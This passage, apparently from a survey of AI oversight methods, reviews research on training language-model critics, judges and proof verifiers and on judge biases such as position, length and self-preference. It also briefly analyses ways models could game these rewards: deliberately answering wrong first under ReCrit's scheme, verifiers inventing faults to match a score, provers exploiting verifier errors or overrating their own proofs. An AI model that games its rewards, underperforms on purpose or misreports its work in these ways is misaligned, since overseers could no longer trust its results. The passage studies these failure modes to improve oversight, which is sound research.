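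CTRL addresses this by instructing the critic, in its prompt, not to provide direct solutions. Xie and colleagues do not report how often the critic complied, and their examples suggest that it is hard to separate a critique from a solution. In one problem, unknown numbers are arranged in a ring, and the program is given whether each neighbouring pair is equal. It must decide whether any numbers fit. The critic writes no code, but it leaves the programmer little to work out. It recommends a union-find structure, which groups items known to be equal, and explains in numbered steps how to fill it and check it for conflicts.

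CTRL also led to larger changes than self-critique. The revised programs had an average similarity to the originals of 0.31 with CTRL and 0.48 with self-critique, where 1 means identical code. Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that the critic will recommend structural changes when they are necessary. The same result could also occur if the critic often supplied a new method instead of diagnosing a fault in the old one.

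Such advice can also make programs slower. In another example, the critic tells the programmer to replace a fast counting method with nested loops over every possible substring. On LiveCodeBench, 16.6% of programs revised after CTRL critiques timed out, compared with 10.5% of first attempts, although more of the revised programs passed overall.

### Critics that approve too much and revisions that do damage

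Critics that approve everything leave errors in place, while critics that object too readily cause the generator to ruin right answers. A reward for corrections alone can push a critic in either direction, as Xi and colleagues found when they compared three versions of it:

- r_refine is 1 if the revised answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
- r_Δ is r_refine minus the same score for the first answer.
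- r_correction is 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, 0.2 for keeping a right answer and 0 if the revised answer is wrong.

When trained with r_refine or r_Δ, the critic protected right answers but corrected few wrong ones. These two rewards may have had the same effect because, for any given first answer, they differ only by a constant and therefore rank critiques identically. When trained with r_correction, the critic corrected more wrong answers but failed to protect the right ones.

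For example, suppose the critic gives an answer a 70% chance of being right. If it advises a change, the generator will always make a right answer wrong and will correct a wrong one half the time. Under r_refine, the average reward is 0.70 for advising no change and 0.15 for advising a change. Under r_correction, the averages are 0.14 and 0.15, so the critic earns slightly more by advising a change to an answer it rates as probably right.

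None of the three rewards taught the critic to recognise both right and wrong answers. It improved on one kind and got worse on the other. Critique-RL therefore trains the verdict first, with a reward r_dis of 1 if the critic correctly says whether the answer is right. In the second stage it maximises the average of

r_refine + β₁ × r_dis − β₂ × (drift from the first-stage critic)

The last term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in RLHF. Xi and colleagues report that judgment improved steadily on both kinds of answer in the first stage, and that the second stage made the feedback more helpful without losing that gain. The remedy relies more on the answer key, since it uses the key to check the first answer as well as the revised one.

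CTRL's figures fit this diagnosis. Its score for telling good programs from bad rose from 61.2 to 68.6 during the supervised stage, when the training critiques drew on real test results. Reinforcement learning then raised it only to 69.1, but it did reduce how often the critic's advice broke correct programs. On CodeContests, this happened to about 23% of correct programs with the untrained critic, 38% after the supervised stage, and 11% after reinforcement learning.

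SCRIT's references reduced blind approval but did not eliminate it. Tang and colleagues found critiques that approved every step until the last, then rejected that one because its answer did not match the reference. The filter is partly meant to remove such critiques. The team also tried planting errors in correct solutions, as OpenAI's contractors had done for CriticGPT, but had the model invent the errors. Most were simple arithmetic slips or mixed-up variables, and training on them lowered the correction score from the starting model's 53.0% to 49.0%.

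Refinements based on DeepCritic's critiques spoiled fewer correct solutions than those based on critiques from its untrained base model. With the 7-billion-parameter generator, DeepCritic's critiques turned 1.4% of the 500 solutions from right to wrong and 4.6% from wrong to right. The base model's critiques turned 2.6% from right to wrong and only 0.8% from wrong to right, so they lowered accuracy overall.

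### Science questions and creative writing

In 2026, researchers extended these methods beyond mathematics and code. *ReCrit*, by Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), covers multiple-choice questions in chemistry, biology and earth science. The project is based at Shanghai AI Laboratory and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, with co-authors at Tsinghua, the Chinese University of Hong Kong, the National University of Singapore and Oxford.

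ReCrit trains the model that answers, not the critic. The model gives an answer, receives a stock comment that challenges it, supports it or asks for a check, and then answers again. The comments contain no scientific information, so a model should change its answer only if it finds its own reason to, but models often give way to pressure. Qwen3-Max, a much larger model, scored 51.2% on the biology questions before such comments and 48.8% after them.

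The reward depends on both answers:

| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1.0 |
| Right | Right | +0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.0 |

On its own, this scheme would encourage a model to get the first answer wrong deliberately, because correcting it later earns a higher reward than being right twice. The training mainly credits the second answer, which should limit the problem. Average accuracy after the comment rose from 38.2% to 51.5% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 45.4% to 55.6% for a 9-billion-parameter one. Part of this gain comes from a separately trained model that reads the exchange and chooses the final option. Xu and colleagues report that rewarding only the final answer brought little improvement.

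ReCrit uses a language-model judge to decide whether each answer is right. On multiple-choice questions, the judge can compare the answer with the known correct option, so ReCrit extends to new subjects but still relies on an answer key. It is indirectly relevant to oversight, because a supervisor's criticism is more useful if the model corrects real errors and does not abandon sound answers merely because someone objects.

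Creative writing and long research reports have no answer key. The clearest attempt to train critics for them comes from outside China. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Michigan, LG AI Research and the University of Illinois at Chicago, uses a language model as a judge. The judge reads the task, the first draft, the critique and the revision. It rates whether the critique found a real weakness, whether the writer followed the critique, whether the criticized aspect improved and whether the revision still fits the task. It then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, which becomes the critic's reward.

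This addresses a weakness of correction success, which credits a critique even when the writer model ignored it and improved the draft another way. In preliminary tests, a judge rated larger critic models' critiques more highly, but the revisions were not reliably better. Larger writer models followed the same critiques more closely and improved more.

The critic and the writer take turns training. After each critic update, the writer learns to prefer its revised drafts to its first drafts, so the critic must adapt to a changing writer. This procedure raised an 8-billion-parameter writer's WritingBench score from 72.33 to 76.72. The trained 8-billion-parameter critic also outperformed a 120-billion-parameter critic without this training.

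Without an answer key, however, the critic's standard for a good critique can be no better than the judge's. In their preliminary tests, Kim and colleagues used OpenAI's open 120-billion-parameter model as the judge. If a model of that size also supplies the reward, training still relies on a stronger teacher, which grades critiques instead of writing them. The writer is trained alongside the critic, but on pairs drawn from revisions made with the critic's help. This tests the critic much less severely than rewarding the writer for drafts in which the critic finds no fault.

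### Weak critics for stronger models

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), all at Rutgers University in the United States, address the supervisor's weakness more directly than the Chinese studies do. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, they argue that a weak model may give useful direction, for instance by identifying a missing condition, even when it could not solve the problem or judge the whole answer.

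On 60 competition problems, Qwen3-1.7B solved 40.0% alone and Qwen3-8B solved 71.7%. When the larger model revised its answers after critiques from the smaller one, it solved 75.0%, a gain of two problems. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, critiques from a 3.8-billion-parameter model raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 61.6% to 72.1%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the gain was only 1.5 points.

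The comparison lacks a run in which the strong model revises its answer without a critique, so some of the gain may come from revision alone. The IFEval results support this possibility. Counting a question as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, the team found that the strong model scored 77.8% without critiques and 90.8% with them. It still scored 88.0% when they deliberately reused a critique that had turned a right answer wrong, wherever they could find one. But on GPQA Diamond, these bad critiques eliminated the gain.

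Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to give the answer it would have given after a critique, without seeing the critique. They kept a critique from the weak supervisor only if it passed a relevance check and the revised answer was correct, so the filtering depended on an answer key. Accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 held-out science questions, it rose from 38.2% to 42.7% at the best of ten checkpoints but fell to 39.3% by the last.

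## Judges and critics as training rewards

Critics that learn from successful corrections need an answer key or a program test during training. Most requests to a language model, such as a request for a letter of complaint, come with neither. For these requests, developers can use a judge's verdict as the reward.

The answering model writes several answers to the same question, and the judge scores each one. Much of the work described here then uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares the answers within the group, as CTRL did with its eight critiques. GRPO makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. If all the answers get the same score, the model learns nothing from the question.

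A conventional reward model outputs only a number. It is fast, but it doesn't explain its score, and it produces the same score each time it is run on the same answer. A generative reward model writes a critique, and a script extracts the score from the text. Because the critique varies between runs, developers can run the model many times on the same answer and combine the scores.

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3 judge answers to open-ended questions for its own training and combined several of its votes. Combining six votes raised the model's accuracy on RewardBench from 87.0% to 89.6%.

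### DeepSeek-GRM

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, set out to build a generative reward model for questions of every kind. The team came from DeepSeek and Tsinghua University. Their model, DeepSeek-GRM, reads a question x and answers y₁ to yₙ and works in three steps:

1. It writes principles, meaning criteria for judging answers to this particular question.
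2. It writes a critique C of the answers according to those principles.
3. It ends the critique with a whole number from 1 to 10 for each answer, which a script extracts as the scores S₁ to Sₙ.

In one example, a user asked for a behavioural neuroscience exam review explained through analogies and metaphors. DeepSeek-GRM generated four weighted principles for judging two answers: depth of the analogies (30%), coverage (30%), clarity (20%) and appeal (20%). It rated the second answer's metaphors as more creative and scored the first answer 8 and the second 9, matching the known preference. A conventional reward model ranked the first answer higher.

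On a set of hard chat questions, the open model Gemma-2-27B judged 59.1% of pairs correctly without principles, 64.0% with its own principles, and 68.0% with GPT-4o principles filtered to keep those that had led to the right verdict. GPT-4o gained nothing from its own unfiltered principles. The filtering used the known preferences for the same questions, so the gain from 64.0% to 68.0% may partly come from leaked information.

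Training had two stages. For the first, an earlier DeepSeek model judged each item three times. The team discarded judgments that contradicted the known preference, dropped items that the model got right all three times, and trained DeepSeek-GRM to imitate the rest. The second stage was reinforcement learning on 237,000 items, with this reward:

+1 if the best answer gets the highest score, with no tie; −1 otherwise

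When there is only one answer to judge, its score must match the known score. The reward does not depend on the principles or the critique, so a judgment that picks the right answer for false reasons still gets +1.

At the time of use, the team runs the model k times, shuffles the answers before each run, and adds up the scores:

final score of answer i = S_i(run 1) + S_i(run 2) + … + S_i(run k)

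The total from 32 runs can range from 32 to 320, which separates answers that a single run would score the same. A second model, the meta RM, rates each run, and the team adds up only the better-rated half. The meta RM was trained on examples labelled by whether the scores matched the known preference, so it predicts whether a verdict is right rather than whether the critique is sound.

The results are average accuracies, in percent, over four test sets:

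| Runs | All runs added up | Better-rated half added up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 | – |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

Liu and colleagues report that using 32 runs gained 3.1 and 4.9 points over a single run with some randomness in word choice. The same model scored 69.9 when it always chose the most likely word, which reduces the gains to 1.1 and 2.9 points. Without principles, the score fell from 69.9 to 67.5.

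On RewardBench, 32 runs of the 27-billion-parameter model scored 88.5%, about the same as one run of a 671-billion-parameter version, which scored 88.4%. Liu and colleagues conclude that adding runs can improve results more than using a larger model. The larger model was at a disadvantage, though, because it was trained on only 50,000 judgments and without reinforcement learning.

More runs helped much less on questions with a definite right answer. DeepSeek-GRM picked the correct one of two answers 59.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and 32 runs raised this only to 60.4%. As with votes from similar models, adding up scores cannot remove a mistake that most runs share. A conventional reward model trained on compatible data did better, at 66.7%. When the team put the right answer in the prompt, DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy rose to 91.6% overall, and from 50.1% to 86.6% on programming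 questions.

Liu and colleagues test DeepSeek-GRM only as a judge. They leave its use in training other models to future work and warn that it is much slower than a conventional reward model because it writes critiques.

### CompassJudger-2

*CompassJudger-2*, the successor to CompassJudger-1, also learns from verdicts that a script can check. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), at Shanghai AI Laboratory and Tsinghua University, had Qwen2.5-72B write judgments in a fixed order: what the user wants, each answer's strengths, then its weaknesses, the reasoning and the verdict. They generated eight candidates at a time and kept those whose verdict matched the known label.

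The student model imitates these judgments, with an extra penalty on the verdict itself:

max(0, 10 − log p(right verdict) + log p(wrong verdict))

The penalty disappears only when the student assigns the right verdict about 22,000 (e^10) times the probability of the wrong one. Zhang, Cao and colleagues derive the penalty from reinforcement learning, but in practice it is closer to imitation with added weight on the verdict, because the judgments come from Qwen2.5-72B rather than the student's own attempts. The penalty raised the 7-billion-parameter version's average score from 69.9 to 72.1, mostly because of gains on one benchmark, RMB.

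| Model | JudgerBenchV2 | JudgeBench | RMB | RewardBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (starting model) | 57.1 | 23.2 | 69.0 | 79.7 | 57.3 |
| CompassJudger-2-7B | 60.5 | 63.1 | 73.9 | 91.0 | 72.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (starting model) | 63.0 | 59.8 | 75.0 | 85.6 | 70.9 |
| CompassJudger-2-32B | 62.2 | 65.5 | 73.0 | 92.6 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 64.4 | 59.7 | 78.2 | 85.2 | 71.9 |
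| Qwen3-235B | 61.4 | 66.0 | 75.6 | 84.7 | 71.9 |

Training improved the smaller model greatly, especially on JudgeBench. The larger model gained only 2.5 points on average and scored lower on two of the four benchmarks. JudgerBenchV2 is the team's own benchmark, and it treats the majority verdict of DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B as the correct answer. Two of those models also appear in the table, so their scores on it partly measure agreement with themselves.

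The team also tested whether critiques from CompassJudger-2-7B help other models improve their answers. Three models answered open-ended questions, then revised their answers after reading the critiques. Average scores rose from 35.4 to 38.5 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 50.3 to 52.3 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 58.6 to 59.5 for InternLM3-8B. Critiques from a rival judge of the same size lowered two of the three scores and barely changed the other. The content of the critiques must therefore have mattered, since a second attempt alone does not explain the gains.

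But on ArenaHard, one of the three benchmarks in this test, CompassJudger-2-7B scored 53.5 when it answered the questions itself. After revising their answers, the other models scored between 32.8 and 51.2. A user would have done better to ask the critic directly, so the test provides little evidence about whether a critic can improve a model stronger than itself.

### Rubrics for open-ended questions

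DeepSeek-GRM writes new principles each time it judges. Many teams instead draw up a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each question, and have the judge check an answer against every item. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, from ShanghaiTech University and the Beijing research institute BIGAI, define the reward as

r = sum of the weights of all criteria met ÷ sum of the positive weights

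Suppose a user describes chest pain. The rubric gives 5 points for advising an emergency call and 3 for asking about other symptoms, and takes off 4 for recommending a drug without knowing the patient's history. An answer that advises the call and recommends a drug gets (5 − 4) ÷ 8 = 0.125, where 8 is the maximum score.

The team trained two small models with such rewards on medical and scientific questions and had a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, grade the results. They varied how the judge worked and measured both how accurate its judgments were and how good the trained models became. When GPT-OSS-20B rated each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of answering true or false, its accuracy fell in all four settings, but the trained models improved in seven of eight comparisons. Zhang, Li and colleagues attribute this to finer scores, which produce fewer ties and so give GRPO more to learn from. Many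 of the differences are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. Even so, a judge's agreement with labels evidently does not fully predict its value as a reward.

The order of critique and verdict also mattered. Judges that gave the verdict before the critique produced the best models, or tied for best, in 12 of 16 settings. The team suggests that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then follow it to a wrong verdict. However, models trained with the smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B, also did slightly better when it wrote its critique last than when it wrote none. No critique preceded the verdict in either case, so that gap must come from the wording of the instructions or from chance. A critique written after the verdict is a justification and may not show readers how the judge decided.

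Judges can also help without further training. When a judge picked the best of four answers, the average gain over a single answer was 7.8 points, and with forty answers it was 17.2. One round of feedback and revision added between 1.1 and 22.8 points. To limit leaks from the rubric, the judge first used it to choose up to three items from a fixed list of improvements, then wrote its feedback without seeing the rubric. The choice of items could still steer the answer towards the grader's criteria. No people took part in the grading, and Zhang, Li and colleagues measured the judges' accuracy against the majority verdict of three strong models.

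Creating a rubric requires knowing at least part of what a good answer contains. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) describes two usual sources: rubrics are either generated by a stronger model, whose limits they inherit, or learned from human labels, which then become the bottleneck.

Rubrics also become less useful as a model improves, because all its answers begin to meet the easy criteria, which then no longer separate good answers from better ones. *RARE* (2026) replaces such criteria with new ones based on differences between the model's current answers. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) compares answers that the model writes with and without seeing the rubric, to find out which criteria it can already meet. Both methods keep the reward informative, but a criterion that separates two answers may not matter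 to a knowledgeable reader.

### DeepSeekMath-V2

Mathematical proofs also lack a short answer that a script could check, but the rules for judging them are much stricter. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) trained one model to check proofs and used it to train another to write them. This company work takes the use of a critic as a reward further than the university studies described so far.

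The team collected 17,503 competition problems and had a DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematical experts scored a sample of these: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. A model called the verifier then learned to read a problem and a proof, without a reference solution, list any faults and give a score. Its reward was

R_format × (1 − |its score − the experts' score|)

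where R_format is 1 if the output has the required form and 0 otherwise.

This reward has the weakness that Tang and colleagues found in CriticBench. If a proof deserves a 0, a verifier that invents a fault and gives a 0 earns full marks. The remedy was a second check, which Shao and colleagues call meta-verification. Experts scored a set of the verifier's analyses, again with 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the reported faults existed and justified the score. A meta-verifier learned to predict these ratings, and the verifier's reward became

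R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

R_score measures how closely the analysis's score for the proof agrees with the experts' score, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating of the analysis. An analysis with an invented fault can now receive no reward even if its score is right. MetaCritique also checks whether the statements in a critique are true, but it only evaluates critiques, whereas here the check is used in training.

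With the second check added to training, the meta-verifier's average quality score for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores for the proofs remained as accurate as before. Because the verifier had been trained to score well with this same meta-verifier, expert ratings of the analyses before and after would have been stronger evidence of improvement.

The prover, the model that writes proofs, also has to assess its own work. When the team simply asked it to do so, it tended to call its proofs correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded both parts:

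R = R_format × (0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z)

R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_Z is high if the prover gives its proof the same score as the verifier does and its self-assessment passes the second check. If the self-assessment gets full marks on that check, the rewards are:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
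| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A prover that cannot solve a problem thus does best to admit it.

As the prover improved, its errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new labelled proofs to keep up. At first, experts labelled them with the help of several verifier analyses for each proof. The team then automated the process:

1. The verifier analyses each proof many times.
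2. Whenever an analysis reports faults, the meta-verifier checks it several times, and the analysis counts as valid if most of these checks confirm it.
3. If enough valid analyses agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score.
4. If no analysis reports a confirmed fault, the proof gets a 1. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgments, but give no figure.

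If a model has a 30% chance of catching a flaw in one reading and the readings are independent, it has only about a 6% chance of missing the flaw in all of eight readings. More readings do not help if the model cannot recognise the flaw at all.

For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, then revised the best proofs until one passed all 64 checks, or for at most 16 rounds. Experts graded the final proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and four and part of a fifth from the 2024 Chinese olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks. When the system failed to solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its own proof.

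### How close this comes to oversight

DeepSeekMath-V2 comes closest so far to supervising work without an answer key. Its verifier never sees a reference solution, in training or in use, whereas SCRIT lost nearly all its improvement in finding errors when its training critiques were written without reference solutions. Unlike SCRIT's critic, the verifier also provided the training reward for a prover that could have learned to exploit its errors. The experts' grades suggest that the prover learned to write sound proofs, at least on competition problems. These grades are much better evidence than the team's comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems, where DeepSeek's own verifier did the grading.

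Still, the verifier and the meta-verifier both learned from people who could already judge olympiad proofs, so the verifier's performance on those proofs may not carry over to work that no expert can follow.

The strict rules of mathematics also help, because one invalid step invalidates a proof and the proof should contain everything a checker needs. DeepSeek reinforced the second requirement by telling the verifier not to give full marks to a proof that relied on a result from another paper without proving it. The quality of advice about chest pain, however, depends on facts about medicine and the patient that the answer may not mention.

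The study does not meet the condition that the supervisor be weaker than the model it supervises. In each round, the prover started from the newly trained verifier, so the two were about equally capable. The team also did not measure whether the analyses improved human judgment. Experts did label proofs with the verifier's help, but the paper describes this as a way to save time and does not compare their accuracy with and without that help.

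Later work uses both the second check and the repeated readings. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) trains a verifier for advanced proofs with a meta-verifier that compares each of the verifier's analyses with an expert's. In use, the verifier reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if all eight readings find it correct. This rule, called pessimistic verification, is suitable when accepting a false proof is worse than rejecting a true one. If each reading wrongly rejects a sound proof 5% of the time, and the readings are independent, eight readings will reject about a third of all sound proofs. The complete method scored an F1 of 82.1 on held-out proofs, well above OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but its training depended on expert assessments even more directly than DeepSeek's did.

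*LeanPRM* (2026) labels a written proof as correct if a Lean version of it compiles and a reviewing model confirms that the two versions match. Using Lean removes most of the need for expert graders, but the labels still depend on a model's judgment that the versions match. That match was the weak point in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result.

*OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) extends meta-verification to images, where the verifier must identify what is wrong with a picture. It compares reasons given in words with reasons given as boxes drawn around the faulty areas. Boxes worked substantially better when the researchers also trained the verdict and the reasons with separate objectives. This is probably because a box's position is easier to check than a sentence, which would again favour tasks where a fault has a precise location.

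## When judges are unreliable

A model trained on a judge's scores can learn the judge's errors along with its valid preferences. Some of these errors are easy to measure because the verdict changes with something irrelevant to quality, such as the order of two answers.

### Position

Suppose a judge scores answers A and B out of ten. On merit, A deserves a 6 and B a 7, but the judge adds 2 points to whichever answer it reads first:

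| Order | Score for A | Score for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 8 | 7 | A |
| B first | 6 | 9 | B |

The answers have not changed, so at least one verdict must be wrong. Averaging the two runs gives A a 7 and B an 8, which restores the right order because each answer received the bonus once. If B had deserved a 9, it would have won both times. Position therefore matters most when the answers are close in quality.

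*Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), an early study from Peking University, the University of Hong Kong and Tencent, found that commercial LLM judges can change their verdicts when the order of the answers is swapped. GPT-4 and ChatGPT each compared ChatGPT's answers to 80 questions with those of Vicuna-13B, an open chat model. Swapping the answers changed GPT-4's verdict on 37 questions and ChatGPT's on 66, although the prompt told the judge to ignore the order. GPT-4 tended to favour the first answer and ChatGPT the second. With ChatGPT as judge, Vicuna-13B won 2.5% of the comparisons when its answers came first and 82.5% when they came second. When GPT-4 compared Vicuna-13B with a weaker model, swapping changed only 4 of the 80 verdicts.

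"Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators" had the judge explain itself before scoring, repeated this three times with the two answers in each order, and averaged the scores. This raised agreement with the majority verdict of three researchers from 52.7% to 62.5% for GPT-4 and from 44.4% to 58.7% for ChatGPT. Auto-J's developers later trained their judge on both orders instead.

Newer models seem less prone to position bias, though not free of it. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) finds it more severe in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters and nearly absent when models reason at length before answering. However, the study covers language models in general, not judges specifically. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could easily be chance. Jiang, Chen and colleagues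 (2026) report in *CodeJudgeBench* that judges of computer code are still sensitive to the order of the answers, and even to variable names.

### Length and self-preference

Judges also tend to prefer longer answers regardless of quality. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) lists this error, along with position bias, among those that raw accuracy hides. *CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the company Xiaohongshu, allows a rough comparison with people because it collected both GPT-4o's and human annotators' preferences between Chinese-language answers. The answers GPT-4o preferred averaged 458 characters and those it rejected averaged 394, a difference of 16%. For the human annotators, the averages were 440 and 433.

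Longer answers can be better, so the gap alone does not prove bias. But the team removed some of GPT-4o's labels so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. A reward model trained on the remaining labels agreed better with people, and its overall score rose from 0.549 to 0.571.

Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs or those of related models, is harder to establish. A judge may choose its own answer because it is better, so a fair test must compare the judge's choices with people's on the same pairs. In the 2023 study, ChatGPT preferred Vicuna-13B's answers to its own 42.5% of the time, averaged over both answer orders, while GPT-4 preferred Vicuna-13B's answers to ChatGPT's 37.5% of the time. ChatGPT therefore showed no sign of favouring itself, although its strong position bias could have hidden a small effect.

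GPT-4 favoured Auto-J's critiques more strongly than graduate students did, which may be because it favours related models. Auto-J's developers suspected that the critiques' tidy structure was the reason, but Auto-J had probably learned that structure from GPT-4, so the two explanations are difficult to separate.

### Judgments that contradict each other

A judge may also give an answer a higher score than its rival and then prefer the rival in a direct comparison. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, measured how often this happens. The team was led from Peking University and presented the work at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Their first measure is

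conflict ratio = pairs where scores and direct comparison disagree ÷ all pairs

A pair of answers counts as a conflict if the higher-scoring answer does not win, or if the scores are equal but one answer wins.

Comparisons can also contradict one another. A judge may prefer A to B and B to C, yet fail to prefer A to C. Or it may call A equal to B and B equal to C, but not A equal to C. For groups of k answers, the measure is

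non-transitivity ratio = groups containing such a contradiction ÷ all groups

A group counts as inconsistent if any of its trios is inconsistent, and a group of five contains ten trios, so this ratio is much higher than the share of inconsistent trios.

Some of these contradictions can arise without a serious error in judgment. On a five-point scale, answers worth 3.6 and 4.4 both get a 4, so a judge that then correctly prefers the better one contradicts its own scores. A judge that cannot detect small differences may likewise rate A equal to B and B equal to C, but detect the larger gap between A and C. Most of the contradictions among comparisons involved ties. The standard method that the team tested also records a tie whenever swapping the order of the answers changes the verdict, so position bias contributes to these contradictions.

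TrustJudge reduces both kinds of contradiction, without further training, by using the probabilities that the judge assigns to its possible verdicts. For scores, the judge rates each answer on a 100-point scale. The method averages the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, and converts the result to the original scale. For example, on a five-point scale, a judge that assigns 60% probability to 4 and 40% to 5 would give 4.4. If the 40% were on 3 instead, it would give 3.6. Taking the most likely score would give 4 in both cases.

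For comparisons, the method adds up the probability of each outcome over both orders:

total for "A wins" = p(A wins, A shown first) + p(A wins, B shown first)

TrustJudge adds the probabilities of each outcome ("A wins", "B wins" or "tie") across both orders of the answers, then picks the outcome with the largest total. Suppose the judge gives A a 60% chance of winning and B 30% when A comes first, then A 40% and B 50% when B comes first. The standard method would record a tie because the two verdicts conflict. TrustJudge gets totals of 1.0 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.2 for a tie, so it picks A.

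The team tested the method on answers to 580 questions from two public benchmarks, with human-checked labels. Each cell gives the percentage before and after the remedy:

| Judge | Conflict ratio | Groups of five with a contradiction | Comparisons matching the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7 → 29.2 | 54.7 → 17.8 | 72.1 → 78.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7 → 23.8 | 37.0 → 8.5 | 75.7 → 81.7 |
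| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3 → 14.9 | 15.2 → 4.4 | 80.4 → 81.6 |
| GPT-4o | 28.0 → 22.6 | 24.3 → 6.0 | 78.7 → 81.5 |

Consistency improved much more than accuracy. With the 70-billion-parameter judge, contradictions among comparisons fell by more than two-thirds, but accuracy rose by only 1.2 points. Even that gain may not reflect better judgment, because a tie counts as wrong whenever the correct label is a win for one side, so breaking ties at random would also raise the score.

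A judge that always chose the longer answer would almost never contradict itself, but it would still be a bad judge. *Reliability without Validity*, a large evaluation by Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), takes its title from this distinction between consistency and correctness. In the rubric experiments by Zhang, Li and colleagues, for example, ratings out of ten were more stable across repeated runs than true-or-false verdicts in seven of eight settings, even though using ratings lowered one judge's accuracy.

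TrustJudge tested the effect of training for reasoning once and found less consistent judgments. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs had a conflict ratio of 58.8%, twice that of the ordinary version. Wang, Song and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics damaged its ability to judge.

TrustJudge's averaging did not reduce reversals in a later study by some of the same researchers. *TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) collected scores and comparisons of robot videos to train a reward model. The scores ranked a pair the opposite way from the comparison in 20.15% of cases before averaging and 20.46% after. The paper's own method changes the scores to fit the comparisons. If a video scored 3 has lost to one scored 2, both get the average of 2.5, rounded up to 3. This removes every reversal from the training data, but it assumes that the comparisons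 are right. On new videos, the trained model's scores and comparisons were consistent 71.9% of the time.

### Long answers and Chinese-language preferences

Judges make more outright errors when answers are long and similar in quality. Fan, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LFQA-E* with 1,618 questions and 7,323 pairs of paragraph-length answers. The team came from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua University and other institutions. The English questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and the Chinese ones came from school and postgraduate exam papers that had not appeared online.

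Each question had an expert-checked reference answer. Annotators picked out the reference's key points and chose the answer that covered them better, or declared a tie. One question was why drinking more does not worsen kidney stone pain. According to the reference, extra urine helps push the stone out. One answer discusses the flow of fluid past the stone, while the other describes the writer's hospital stay, so the first is better.

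The judges also saw the reference. These are the percentages of correct verdicts, where guessing among three options would give 33%:

| Judge | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| People with doctorates | 83.3 | 76.5 |
| o1-mini | 62.9 | 58.9 |
| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 53.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57.9 | 53.8 |
| Auto-J (bilingual version) | 66.8 | 51.9 |
| Always choosing the longer answer | 42.8 | 52.6 |

In Chinese, Auto-J did slightly worse than a rule based only on length. GPT-5, which the team tested separately, averaged 62.5% across both languages, far below the human average of 79.9%. The models were worst at recognising ties. Even the best of those tested, GPT-4o, identified only 9.2% of the English ties and 14.6% of the Chinese ones. Most of the errors the team examined came from missing the key points or failing to penalise irrelevant and false statements.

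On the Chinese questions, every method was less accurate when both answers came from models, and DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell by 14.2 points. The models were GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B, which were already old. Fan and colleagues avoided stronger models because annotators would have found their answers too hard to tell apart, which would have raised the cost. The benchmark therefore leaves out the hardest cases, as PandaLM's test set does.

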